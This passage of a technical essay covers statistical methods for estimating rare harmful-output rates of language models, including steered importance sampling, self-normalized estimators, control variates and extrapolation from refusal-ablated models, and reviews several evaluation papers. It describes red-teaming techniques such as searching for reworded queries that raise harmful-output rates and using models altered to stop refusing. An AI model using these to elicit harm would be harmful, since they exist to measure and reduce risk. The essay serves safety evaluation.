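The steering strength, the mixing fraction α and the switching point define a grid of possible proposals. Angell and colleagues choose among them with the cross-entropy method, a standard tool of rare-event simulation. They try to find the proposal q with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal q*, which is the target restricted to its harmful outputs. This divergence is the average of log(q*/q) over outputs of q*.

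Weighted draws stand in for samples from q*. The procedure draws k outputs, each from a randomly chosen setting on the grid, then judges them and computes their weights. For every candidate setting φ it calculates

L(φ) = −(1/k) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ) log q_φ(xᵢ)

and keeps the setting with the lowest value. In other words, it picks the proposal under which the harmful draws, counted by their weights, are most probable. The same draws score every candidate, so a large grid needs no extra sampling. If none of the draws is harmful, though, L is zero for every setting and the method has nothing to go on.

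A low cross-entropy doesn't guarantee a low variance. The divergence depends on the logarithm of q*/q, while the variance depends on the ratio itself, so a harmful output that the proposal almost never produces raises the variance much more than the divergence. Three candidate proposals for the toy target show the difference.

| Refusal / A / B | Cross-entropy | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 1.39 | 1.72 |
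| 50% / 40% / 10% | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 10% / 89% / 1% | 1.01 | 3.72 |

The method would choose the last candidate, which has the highest variance of the three.

There is some evidence that choosing the steering strength by cross-entropy worked in practice. Angell and colleagues compared 500-sample estimates at several strengths with plain estimates from 10,000 samples. The strength chosen by cross-entropy had the lowest squared error for every target model they considered. They tuned on 10% of the queries and used a single strength for the whole dataset, so it may suit some queries badly.

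The final estimate is ordinary importance sampling, not SNIS, so the accuracy results below say nothing directly about the self-normalized estimator.

### The tests and their results

The main test used the 313 StrongREJECT queries and the five open-weight models from the repeated-sampling experiment. For each query, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 outputs from the chosen proposal and compared the weighted estimate with the harmful fraction among 10,000 plain samples. The two values were close for most queries. Weighted estimates also approached the 10,000-sample fraction in fewer samples than plain estimates did.

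They summarize the gain as 10 to 20 times fewer samples for equal accuracy, and report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate near 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 plain samples would contain no harmful output 95% of the time.

A second test covered sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), neither of which users had asked for. Each trait had 20 harmless but leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of an invented tree-dwelling octopus. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for the trait, and an answer counted only if both scores reached 50. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

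The experiment with reworded queries checked the importance sampling estimates against plain sampling. After using the estimates to pick the most dangerous of 25 rewrites for each query, Angell and colleagues drew 100 plain samples for each of 100 queries. On Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original queries produced at least one harmful output, against 61% of the worst rewrites. The figures were 5% and 31% on Phi-4, and 17% and 64% on Qwen2.5-7B. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to pick overestimates, so the chosen rewrites could be expected to be somewhat less dangerous than estimated, but the estimates clearly helped identify risky wordings.

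### How much the tests establish

The factor of 10 to 20 partly reflects the experiment's design. The weighted runs used 500 or 1,000 samples and the reference used 10,000. Because no comparison can show that an estimate is more accurate than its reference, the true gain could be larger on some queries. The factor measures the reduction in samples. Computation falls by less, because every mixed token requires running both the steered model and the target.

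A bigger problem is that the comparison left out every query for which the 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful output. Going by the repeated-sampling counts, about 311 of the 313 queries remained for Llama-3.2-1B, but only about 85 for Phi-4 and 56 for Olmo-3-7B. The evidence is therefore weakest for the safest models, where the method is most needed. If importance sampling had produced an estimate of 1 in 100 for one of the omitted queries, the comparison would not have shown the mistake.

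Leaving out the zeros can also make a correct estimate look wrong. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the reference has about a 10% chance of containing a harmful output. When it does contain one, the rate it gives is at least 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the true rate.

There is no check on very small estimates. For the query with an estimated rate of 5 × 10⁻¹² on Phi-4, even 10,000 plain samples without a single harmful output would only rule out rates above about 3 in 10,000, which is 60 million times higher. The estimate does show that the harmful texts the proposal produced are extremely unlikely under the target, but the target could produce other kinds of harmful text that the proposal rarely or never produced. On Qwen2.5-7B the estimate for the same query was exactly zero, while one rewrite had an estimated rate of 14%.

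The method also requires the model's weights, because steering changes internal activations. An outside auditor with only API access therefore can't use it. Angell and colleagues suggest looking for proposals that need only output probabilities and the ability to fill in the start of an answer.

### A less favorable rerun

Liu and colleagues ran the method as a baseline for a competing one. On Llama-3.1-8B, they used 1,024 samples, averaged five runs, and took 10,000 plain samples as the reference.

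| Kind of harm | Reference rate | Proposal's harmful share | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 1.79% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 2.13% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 0.57% |

The errors are 31%, 44% and 129%, but it is hard to judge the method from them. The third column shows that in two of the three categories, the proposal meant to be unsafe was harmful less often than the target. Either the tuning failed or the method is difficult to reproduce, and these results don't show which.

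Their other experiment is more worrying, because the proposal produced harmful outputs 45% of the time and the estimates were still poor. The target was TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and the event was a toxic story, with a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. With perfect matching, the relative variance per sample would have been about 1.2. Across 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the standard deviation of the estimates was three times the true rate, which implies a relative variance per sample of about 130,000, compared with about 81,000 for plain sampling. Practically all of the variance above 1.2 comes from weights that differ between harmful outputs, or between runs that ended up with different proposals.

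Liu and colleagues instead propose weighted ensemble sampling, which draws only from the target. It grows many partial outputs at once and periodically sorts them into groups by how likely they seem to end in harm. It then copies outputs in the groups that seem more likely to end in harm and drops some in the crowded ones, dividing each group's total probability among the members that remain. The estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed, and it uses no ratios between two models that could become very large. In the toxic-story test, its best version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling, and on the three kinds of harm above, its errors were 14% to 26%.

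The weighted ensemble's estimates also stay more accurate when the definition of harm changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity cutoff and reused the old samples, the steered proposal's estimate went from 3% off to 58% too low, while most versions of the weighted ensemble stayed within about 2%. An evaluator who expects to revise the judge should plan to make a new proposal each time.

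### Changing the parameters instead of the activations

Yang and colleagues train a copy of the target to use as the proposal. The training objective rewards a signal correlated with the event and penalizes departures from the target's token probabilities. The penalty grows when the importance weights become too uneven and shrinks when they are even enough, which addresses both terms of the variance formula.

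Their evaluation covers much rarer events than the tests on harmful answers, because they chose events whose probabilities they could estimate accurately. A typical event is that a particular token appears somewhere in the output. The model assigns that token a probability at each step, so every ordinary output helps to measure the event's probability, even if the token never occurs. On GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model, they obtained reference values down to 10⁻⁹ with relative standard errors of about 1%.

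For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the trained proposals were on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included in the comparison. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

For these events the training signal is the token's own log probability, which is a very direct guide. Nobody has such a signal for "this answer helps someone commit fraud", and preliminary experiments by Yang and colleagues found larger errors when the signal matched the event less well. Importance sampling achieved the 800-fold gain with a well-made proposal, and we should not expect the same gain for harmful answers.

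### Rare inputs

The first work on very rare language model outputs varied the input and held the output rule fixed. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how often a random input makes a chosen token score highest in transformers with one, two and four layers. Parulekar and Liu later took up the same question. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls.

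Importance sampling searched for inputs that favored the chosen token and reweighted them. Activation extrapolation instead fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs, then calculated how much of that distribution would lead the model to output the token. One version split each recorded activation into two parts and combined parts from different inputs, turning 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling did better overall, and both approaches beat plain sampling.

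The argument for extrapolating anyway is that it doesn't require finding an input that causes a failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there may be too many inputs to search thoroughly, so methods that rely on finding failures can't give confidence that none exist. Parulekar and Liu later found that searching for inputs often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. When they compared activation-based methods, the best one depended on how errors were penalized. The older extrapolation method could do best when underestimates were penalized heavily, because it tended to overestimate.

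### Markov chain sampling

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample rare outputs by repeatedly editing a finished text. Each step cuts the text at a random point, has the model generate a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favors extreme scores. Over many steps, the texts follow the model's distribution tilted towards those scores. The researchers run the procedure at several strengths of tilt and combine all the samples, estimating the unknown normalizing constants from the same samples.

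Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, measuring how hard its stories were to read and how probable they were under the model. With about 400 million generated tokens for each approach, the edited samples reached probability densities orders of magnitude below those that plain sampling could detect. In the far tail, some estimates changed by nearly their full size when the chains ran twice as long, and the researchers trust those estimates only to about an order of magnitude.

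In its basic form, the method needs only completions, so it can be used on models whose weights are secret. But it needs a score that changes gradually, because a yes-or-no verdict on harm has no intermediate values to steer the chain toward harmful outputs. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events, it never reached those with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

### Forecasting the worst queries

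A developer may care more about the most dangerous of the next hundred thousand queries than about any single query. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test set to forecast how dangerous that query will be. They estimate each test query's probability p of producing the harmful behavior and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores grow linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

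For instance, if the worst query in 100 typically has p = 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has p = 0.001, then −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. The forecast multiplies −log p by the same factor for every further tenfold increase in the number of queries, which gives p = 0.0056 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 0.02 for the worst in 100,000.

On requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to Claude models, 86% of forecasts extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings for the worst query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that this kind of forecast usually overestimates risk, but underestimates it when the test set misses a rare type of query with a high failure rate.

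The forecast needs a harm rate for every test query, and estimating these by plain sampling takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues mostly substituted the probability of one fixed harmful text, or of a keyword in it. Angell and colleagues propose using importance sampling estimates instead. They used 30% of their reworded queries to predict the worst-case risk of the other 70%, with good agreement. They split the reworded queries at random, so versions of the same original query almost certainly fell on both sides, which makes the test easier than forecasting for new topics.

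### Extrapolating between two models

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) estimate failure rates without importance weights. They blend the target's token scores with those of a version that no longer refuses, and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. Below a compliance rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate fell in a nearly straight line as the blend approached the target. For example, if blends with 40%, 60% and 80% of the target complied at rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, extending the line to the target would give 0.01%.

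They tested this on Qwen 3 4B, using HarmBench requests that the model had not complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to distinguish requests that succeeded at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that never did. Extrapolation did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs, and it did better than importance sampling.

The score measured only how well each method ranked the requests, so a method that made every rate ten times too high would have scored as well as one that estimated the rates correctly. The result also doesn't show how well importance sampling works with the mixing, switching and tuning described above, because the baseline drew directly from the version that no longer refuses.

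A commenter on the post raised a deeper objection. Suppose the target calls a user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and a "numbskull" once in a million, while the altered model often uses "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". Blending in more of the altered model makes only "numbskull" more common, so extrapolating the line gives an estimate of one in a million. The true rate of insults is 11 times that, and more outputs from the same blends would not correct the error. Importance sampling would usually make the same mistake in a short run, but enough draws would correct it, provided the proposal can produce "buffoon" at all.

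Pernice and Aranguri also tried SNIS in this experiment and found that it did worse than ordinary importance sampling, but they give no figures or explanation. It probably did worse because SNIS also has to estimate the total weight. Most of that weight belongs to the target's refusals, which a model altered to stop refusing hardly ever produces.

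## Why the self-normalized estimator has a variance floor for rare events

Because SNIS has to estimate the total weight, better proposals can reduce its variance only to a certain level. For a rare event, its relative variance is about 4 even with the ideal proposal, while the relative variance of ordinary importance sampling can approach zero.

### The variance of a ratio

The SNIS estimate is the ratio p̃ = N̂/D̂, where N̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ) is the average weighted harm and D̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) is the average weight. With exact weights, N̂ has mean p and D̂ has mean 1. An unknown constant factor in the weights cancels in the ratio, so we can calculate the variance as if the weights were exact.

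A ratio of two random averages has no simple variance formula. The delta method gets around this by replacing the ratio with a straight-line approximation. Subtracting p from the estimate gives

p̃ − p = (N̂ − pD̂)/D̂,

which is exact. In a large sample D̂ is close to 1, so dividing by it barely changes the error:

p̃ − p ≈ N̂ − pD̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)(h(xᵢ) − p).

The right-hand side is an average of n independent terms, each with mean zero. Its variance is therefore the mean square of one term, divided by n:

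n · Var(p̃) ≈ E_q[w(x)²(h(x) − p)²].

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, gives an equivalent formula. For a yes-or-no event it splits into two sums. The factor h − p is 1 − p for a harmful output and −p for a benign one, and q(x)w(x)² equals π(x)²/q(x), so

n · Var(p̃) ≈ (1 − p)² Σ_harmful π(x)²/q(x) + p² Σ_benign π(x)²/q(x).

The relative variance is what matters here, and dividing by p² to obtain it cancels the p² in front of the second sum. The benign sum therefore contributes its full value, however small p is.

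With the original proposal in the three-answer toy case, the harmful answers contribute 2.72 to the relative variance of SNIS and the refusal contributes 2.00, for a total of 4.72, compared with 1.72 for ordinary importance sampling.

Because q(x) is in the denominator of both sums, the variance is high if the proposal undersamples any large group of the target's outputs. Suppose one standard refusal makes up 60% of the target's answers, and the proposal produces it once in 1,000 draws. That refusal alone adds 0.6²/0.001 = 360 to the relative variance of SNIS, so reaching a 10% error takes 36,000 more draws. It adds nothing to the variance of ordinary importance sampling.

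### The best proposal and the floor

A mean square is never smaller than the square of the mean. Applied to the variance formula, this gives

E_q[w²(h − p)²] ≥ (E_q[w|h − p|])² = (E_π|h − p|)².

The last step holds because weighting turns an average under q into an average under π, so the bound no longer depends on the proposal. Under the target, |h − p| equals 1 − p with probability p, and equals p with probability 1 − p. Its average is 2p(1 − p), and so

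n · Var(p̃) ≥ 4p²(1 − p)².

Owen and Zhou (2020), in *The Square Root Rule for Adaptive Importance Sampling*, state this floor for any event. The variance reaches the floor only when w(x)|h(x) − p| is the same for every output, which requires a proposal proportional to π(x)|h(x) − p|. Hesterberg found this optimum in his 1988 doctoral thesis. Under this proposal, the total probability of harmful outputs is proportional to p(1 − p), and that of benign outputs to (1 − p)p. Because these are equal, the best SNIS proposal is the one in the two-class example with s = 0.5, which produces harmful outputs exactly half the time and keeps the target's proportions within each class.

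Dividing the floor by p² gives a relative variance of 4(1 − p)², which is just under 4 for a rare event. Reaching a 10% relative error therefore takes about 400 draws, whether the harm rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion. Relative variance is the most common measure of accuracy in rare-event research, according to *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025), and the usual aim is to stop it from growing quickly as the event becomes rarer. SNIS with its best proposal easily meets that aim and looks poor only in comparison with ordinary importance sampling.

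SNIS has a variance floor because, in large samples, it behaves like ordinary importance sampling applied to h − p, which is positive for harmful outputs and negative for benign ones. Ordinary importance sampling can reach zero variance for a harm indicator, but Llorente and Martino show that it cannot for a quantity that takes both signs. Under the best single proposal, harmful and benign draws are equally likely, and each harmful draw contributes +2p(1 − p) to the sum while each benign draw contributes −2p(1 − p). The error comes from the chance imbalance between the two kinds of draw. No other single proposal makes this error smaller, but drawing the numerator and denominator from separate proposals can reduce it.

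The floor also changes how to tune a proposal. The cross-entropy method tunes the proposal toward the target distribution restricted to harmful outputs, where s = 1. That suits ordinary importance sampling, but once s passes one half, further tuning moves the proposal away from the optimum for SNIS. Branchini and Elvira (2024), in *Generalizing Self-Normalized Importance Sampling with Couplings*, point out that the most widely used adaptive methods choose proposals without accounting for the use of SNIS in the final estimate.

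### How the cost depends on the harmful share

Substituting the weights from the two-class example into the variance formula gives SNIS a relative variance of

(1 − p)²/(s(1 − s)).

For ordinary importance sampling it was (1 − s)/s. The table gives the number of draws needed for a 10% error at p = 1 in 10,000, calculated from the formulas and not measured on a language model.

| Harmful share s | Ordinary importance sampling | SNIS |
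|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (plain sampling) | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | about 10,100 |
| 0.1 | 900 | about 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.9 | about 11 | about 1,100 |
| 0.99 | about 1 | about 10,100 |

SNIS needs about 1/(1 − s)² times as many draws as the other method, where s is the share of draws that are harmful. The two methods therefore need nearly the same number of draws when s is small, but the gap grows quickly as s rises. The SNIS column is symmetric around 50%, so a proposal that produces harmful outputs 99% of the time is no better than one that produces them 1% of the time. The exact share matters little near 50%, and the relative variance stays below 5 for any s between about 28% and 72%.

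SNIS can fail completely on a small sample when the harmful share s is high. If every draw is harmful, the numerator equals the denominator and the estimated harm rate is exactly 1. With 100 draws at s = 0.99, this happens in about 37% of runs. Another 37% contain exactly one benign output, which happens to give the correct rate. The rest contain two or more and give about half the true rate or less. Ordinary importance sampling on the same draws would be within about 2% of the true rate in 98% of runs.

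The delta method does not account for these failures. Owen warns that it gives the variance of an approximation to the estimate, which need not be close to the variance of the estimate itself. At s = 0.9 with 100 draws, the formula gives a relative standard error of about 33%. But about one run in 38,000 has no benign output and returns 1 instead of 0.0001, and those few runs raise the true mean squared error to about 24,000 times the predicted value. At 1,100 draws, the number in the table, the chance of such a run is below 10⁻⁵⁰, too small to affect the error noticeably.

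### Covering the target's refusals

The table assumes that the proposal's benign outputs are like the target's. A model altered to comply may violate this assumption badly, because its harmless outputs may be rambling or useless answers, whereas the target politely refuses.

The mismatch measure D from the formula for ordinary importance sampling has a benign counterpart, D_b, defined in the same way for the benign outputs. Splitting each sum in the variance formula by class gives

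relative variance of SNIS ≈ (1 − p)² [(1 + D)/s + (1 + D_b)/(1 − s)].

Suppose refusals make up 99% of the target's benign outputs but only 5% of the proposal's. Then 1 + D_b is 0.99²/0.05 + 0.01²/0.95, or about 19.6. Even with perfectly matched harmful outputs and the ideal harmful share, s = 0.5, SNIS has a relative variance of about 41, ten times the floor. Ordinary importance sampling still has a relative variance of 1.

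Hesterberg measured this effect in a simulation. He estimated the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 2.326, which is 1%. His proposal was the same curve centered at 2.326. Half its draws therefore fell in the event, but it seldom produced values near 0, where most of the target's probability lies. He repeated the experiment 2,000 times with 40 draws each, then tried proposals that mixed in some of the original curve. The table converts his mean squared errors into typical errors as a percentage of the true probability.

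| Proposal | Ordinary importance sampling | SNIS |
|---|---|---|
| Moved curve only | 26% | 203% |
| 90% moved curve, 10% target | 27% | 49% |
| 50% moved curve, 50% target | 36% | 40% |

SNIS with the moved curve had a larger error than plain sampling, whose error was 157%. By the large-sample formula, draws outside the event contributed about 98% of the SNIS variance. Mixing 10% of the target into the proposal cut the SNIS error to a quarter of its previous value and barely increased the error of ordinary importance sampling.

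For harm rates, the same remedy is to choose the target or an unsafe model at random for each whole output. With SNIS, this caps the weights, and the target also supplies benign outputs in the right proportions. A half-and-half mixture gives every output at least half the probability that either model gives it. Therefore no weight can exceed 2, the benign outputs add at most 2 to the relative variance, and the harmful outputs add at most 2(1 + D)/s₁, where s₁ is the unsafe model's own harmful share. In the example with too few refusals, the total falls from 41 to at most 6.

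Hesterberg generally drew between 10% and 50% of the samples from the target, and recommends a larger fraction when the final estimate is self-normalized. For ordinary importance sampling with a good proposal, drawing half the samples from the target would be wasteful, since nearly all of those draws would contribute nothing to the estimate.

### Why shared draws add to the variance

SNIS uses the same draws in its numerator and denominator. Expanding the variance of N̂ − pD̂ shows what this does:

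relative variance ≈ n · Var(N̂)/p² + n · Var(D̂) − 2n · Cov(N̂, D̂)/p.

The first term is the relative variance of ordinary importance sampling. The second is the variance of a single weight. The covariance in the third is positive if N̂ and D̂ tend to be too high together, and these errors partly cancel in the ratio. The terms for the two-class example are as follows.

| Harmful share s | Numerator | Denominator | Cross term | Total |
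|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.01 | +1.98 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.11 | +2.00 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | +2.00 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 9.00 | +2.00 | 11.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 98.98 | +2.00 | 101 |

The cross term is positive in every row, so the errors in the numerator and denominator reinforce each other. Suppose 100 draws at s = 0.5 include 55 harmful outputs instead of 50, which makes the numerator 10% too high. Benign outputs carry nearly all the weight, and there are only 45 of them, so the denominator is 10% too low. The SNIS estimate, which is the ratio of the two, is then 22% too high.

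In their Proposition 2.1, Branchini and Elvira give the three-term split with mean squares and a mean product in place of variances and a covariance. At s = 0.5, their terms are about 2, 2 and 0. Subtracting the means gives 1, 1 and +2. The total is the same, but only the form with the covariance shows how the two errors move together.

It also gives a simple rule for when sharing helps. The mean of w²h under the proposal is p times the average weight of the target's harmful outputs, so for a single draw

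Cov(wh, w) = p(E[w(x) | x harmful] − 1).

Sharing gives a lower variance than two independent samples from the same proposal only if this average weight is above 1. A proposal that oversamples all harmful outputs evenly gives each of them a weight of p/s, which is far below 1, so sharing raises the variance. This rule follows from Branchini and Elvira's formula in a short derivation, but they do not state it, and it still needs to be tested on a language model.

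Sharing draws helps only when the average weight is above 1. The relative variance of the numerator grows with the same average, which is exactly 1 for plain sampling, so any proposal that meets this condition is worse than plain sampling for estimating the numerator.

Even then, sharing the draws helps very little when harm is rare. The earlier toy proposal gives answer A half the time and answer B, which has a weight of 200, once in ten million draws, so the average weight of harmful outputs is 40. The numerator contributes about 400,000 to the relative variance, and sharing the draws removes only 78 of that. In general, sharing can't remove more than a fraction 2p of the numerator's variance, which is 0.02% when p is 1 in 10,000.

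Statisticians often recommend self-normalization because in many problems the draws with large weights affect the numerator too. Khan and Ugander (2023), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, give an example from survey sampling, where a respondent's weight is one divided by the chance of observing that person. All ten people in a population have the value 1. Nine are observed half the time and the tenth once in 100,000 surveys. If the tenth person appears along with four others, the ordinary estimate of the average jumps to about 10,000. The self-normalized estimate remains exactly 1, because the huge weight enters both the numerator and the denominator. In a harm-rate estimate, however, the large weights belong to refusals, which enter only the denominator.

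Separate independent samples would remove the cross term, but each pair would take two outputs instead of one. At s = 0.5, the relative variance would be 2 per pair, so reaching a 10% error would take 200 pairs, or 400 outputs, the same as SNIS. At s = 0.9, it would take about 1,800 outputs, compared with 1,100 for SNIS. Sharing draws therefore raises the variance in both cases but doesn't increase the total number of outputs needed.

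### Using the mean weight when the constant is known

When the exact weights are available, there is a better use for the average weight than dividing by it. Its true mean is 1, so any departure from 1 in the sample is a known error, and it may reveal something about the unknown error in N̂. Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a control variate. Firth (2011), in *On improved estimation for importance sampling*, studies the estimates

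p̂_c = N̂ + c(1 − D̂),

where c is a fixed coefficient. Each is unbiased, as long as the proposal covers the whole target. Setting c = 0 gives ordinary importance sampling. Setting c = p gives p + (N̂ − pD̂), which is the linearized form of SNIS. To first order, then, SNIS is a control-variate estimate whose coefficient is always p, whether or not that value suits the problem.

The best coefficient is Cov(wh, w)/Var(w), so it has the same sign as the covariance. In the two-class example it works out as

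c = −p(1 − s)/(s − p),

which is almost exactly −p at s = 0.5. SNIS uses a coefficient of the right size with the wrong sign. In the sample with 55 harmful outputs, N̂ was 0.00011 and D̂ was 0.9. The best coefficient gives 0.00011 − 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, the true rate. SNIS makes the correction in the opposite direction, turning an error of 10% into one of about 20%.

The two-class example overstates the benefit of the control variate, because it has only two distinct weights and the control variate can then remove all the variance. The three-answer toy case is more realistic. Its relative variance is 4.72 for SNIS, 1.72 for ordinary importance sampling and 0.72 for the control variate with the best coefficient. The average weight shows whether the sample has too many harmful outputs, and correcting for this removes the term (1 − s)/s. It doesn't show whether the sample has too many A's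 relative to B's, so the mismatch term D/s remains.

In practice, one estimates the coefficient from the sample by regressing w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ) on w(xᵢ) by least squares. This introduces a bias that becomes negligible in large samples. Firth tested this method on a running total of random steps that stops when it falls to −4 or below or reaches 7 or above. The steps are negative on average, and the aim is to estimate the probability of ending at 7 or above. The proposal reverses the drift, so most runs end there. Firth made 1,000 estimates of 10,000 draws each for four step sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimates as a percentage of the true probability.

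| True probability | Ordinary importance sampling | SNIS | Fitted control variate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.144 | 0.76% | 1.8% | 0.17% |
| 0.041 | 0.49% | 2.7% | 0.23% |
| 0.0099 | 0.38% | 4.1% | 0.29% |
| 0.00051 | 0.49% | 12% | 0.47% |

SNIS was worse than ordinary importance sampling every time, by a factor of about 25 for the rarest event. For that event, it still beat plain sampling, which would have had an error of about 44%.

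The fitted control variate was much better than ordinary importance sampling for the most common event but made almost no difference for the rarest, as the variance terms predict. In a typical sample for the rarest event, fewer than 100 of the 10,000 draws ended at the bottom. The share of draws in the event hardly varied, so the control variate had little to correct. It can help more when the proposal produces harm half the time, provided that the proposal's benign weights are fairly even. If those weights vary as much as in the example where only 5% of the proposal's benign outputs were refusals, the control variate lowers the relative variance only from 1 to about 0.97.

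Fitting a coefficient can also increase the error in small samples. In Hesterberg's experiment with 40 draws from the moved curve, the fitted estimate had a typical error of 48%, against 26% for ordinary importance sampling. When the target made up 10% of the sampling mixture, both had errors of about 27%. He recommends the ordinary estimate for small probabilities and the fitted one for most other problems.

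Owen also reports that, with the best coefficients, a mixture estimate has a variance no higher than an estimate that keeps only the draws from the best component. If half the draws come from the target and half from an unsafe model, the variance is therefore at most twice what the unsafe model alone would give with the same total number of draws. SNIS has no such guarantee, and its floor remains at 4 however good the unsafe model is.

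Khan and Ugander reach a similar result by changing the divisor. Their estimate, translated into importance sampling, is N̂/(1 − λ + λD̂). It equals the ordinary estimate at λ = 0 and SNIS at λ = 1, and they choose λ from the data to minimize the variance. They find that the best λ is below 1 when larger responses are more likely to be observed, as they are under a harmful proposal. In their survey setting, the best λ for a yes-or-no response is never negative, because no one's chance of being observed exceeds 1 and so no weight is below 1. Importance weights can be below 1, and in the two-class example at s = 0.5 the best λ is about −1.

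So for most harm-rate estimates there is no reason to self-normalize, and neither Angell and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues do. But when a normalizing constant is unknown, the mean of the raw weights is also unknown, so neither the ordinary estimate nor the control variate can be used.

One of Wu and Hilton's methods for rare inputs uses a proposal of this kind. A Markov chain samples inputs in proportion to their original probability times exp(M/T), where M is the model's score for the chosen token and T is a temperature. At lower temperatures, the chosen token scores highest more often. A sensible starting temperature for an SNIS estimate from such a chain would be one at which the token scores highest in about half the samples. A lower temperature would produce more examples of the rare event but a less accurate estimate of its probability.

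## Separate proposals for the numerator and the denominator

SNIS has a variance floor because the same draws must include both harmful outputs for the numerator and refusals for the denominator. Estimating the numerator and denominator from two independent samples, each with its own proposal, avoids the floor. The numerator proposal q₁ concentrates on harmful outputs, and the denominator proposal q₂ stays close to the target.

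Let π_u(x) = Zπ(x) be the target's unnormalized density, which we can compute even though Z is unknown. With n₁ draws xᵢ from q₁ and n₂ draws zⱼ from q₂, the two-proposal estimate is

p̂ = [(1/n₁) Σ π_u(xᵢ)h(xᵢ)/q₁(xᵢ)] / [(1/n₂) Σ π_u(zⱼ)/q₂(zⱼ)].

The numerator average estimates Zp and the denominator average estimates Z, so Z cancels in the ratio. Suppose Z is 50 in the three-answer toy case, so the unnormalized densities are 49.995 for the refusal, 0.004 for A and 0.001 for B. If q₁ draws A 80% of the time and B 20%, every numerator draw has weight 0.005. If q₂ is the target, every denominator draw has weight 50. Any pair of draws, one from each proposal, then gives 0.005/50 = 0.0001, the exact harm rate.

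### Why the floor disappears

Independent errors don't reinforce or cancel each other on average, so in large samples their variances add:

Var(p̂)/p² ≈ V₁/n₁ + V₂/n₂.

V₁ is the relative variance of ordinary importance sampling under q₁, and V₂ is the variance of the exact weight π/q₂ under q₂. V₁ goes to zero as q₁ approaches the target restricted to harmful outputs, and V₂ goes to zero as q₂ approaches the whole target. SNIS uses the same distribution for q₁ and q₂, so reducing one term increases the other.

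*Target–Aware Bayesian Inference* (Rainforth, Goliński and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best split of a fixed budget makes n₁ and n₂ proportional to √V₁ and √V₂. The relative variance per draw is then (√V₁ + √V₂)², which is below the SNIS floor of 4 whenever √V₁ + √V₂ is below 2. The table applies this to the two-class example. SNIS would need about 40,000 draws for a 1% error even with the best possible proposal.

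| Harmful share of q₁ | Harmful share of q₂ | Total draws for a 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 12,100 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1,900 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 400 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 (the target itself) | about 100 |

Separate proposals are also easier to tune. The ideal SNIS proposal depends on p, the number we are trying to estimate, but the ideal q₁ and q₂ can both be computed up to a constant without knowing p. An evaluator can therefore keep tuning q₁ with the cross-entropy method past the point where half of its outputs are harmful.

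### From computer failures to Bayesian statistics

Goyal, Heidelberger and Shahabuddin introduced the idea in 1987 for simulations of highly reliable computer systems. They wanted to know how often such a system is available. This is a ratio of two averages, and only one of them depends on rare failures. They used importance sampling for that average and simulated the other directly.

A year later, *Variance reduction in mean time to failure simulations* (Shahabuddin, Nicola and colleagues, 1988) compared shared and separate samples on a related problem. The simulated system had ten types of component, two of each, and worked as long as at least one of each type did. The mean time to failure equals the average time until the system either fails or has every component working again, divided by the probability that it fails first. The difficulty is the same as with a harm rate, although the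 rare event here is in the denominator.

Their proposal made further component failures more likely whenever a repair was also possible. The table shows the results when components failed at 1/100,000 of the repair rate. Each run simulated 4 million events. The errors are half-widths of 99% confidence intervals, as a percentage of the true mean time to failure. Direct simulation had an error of 62%.

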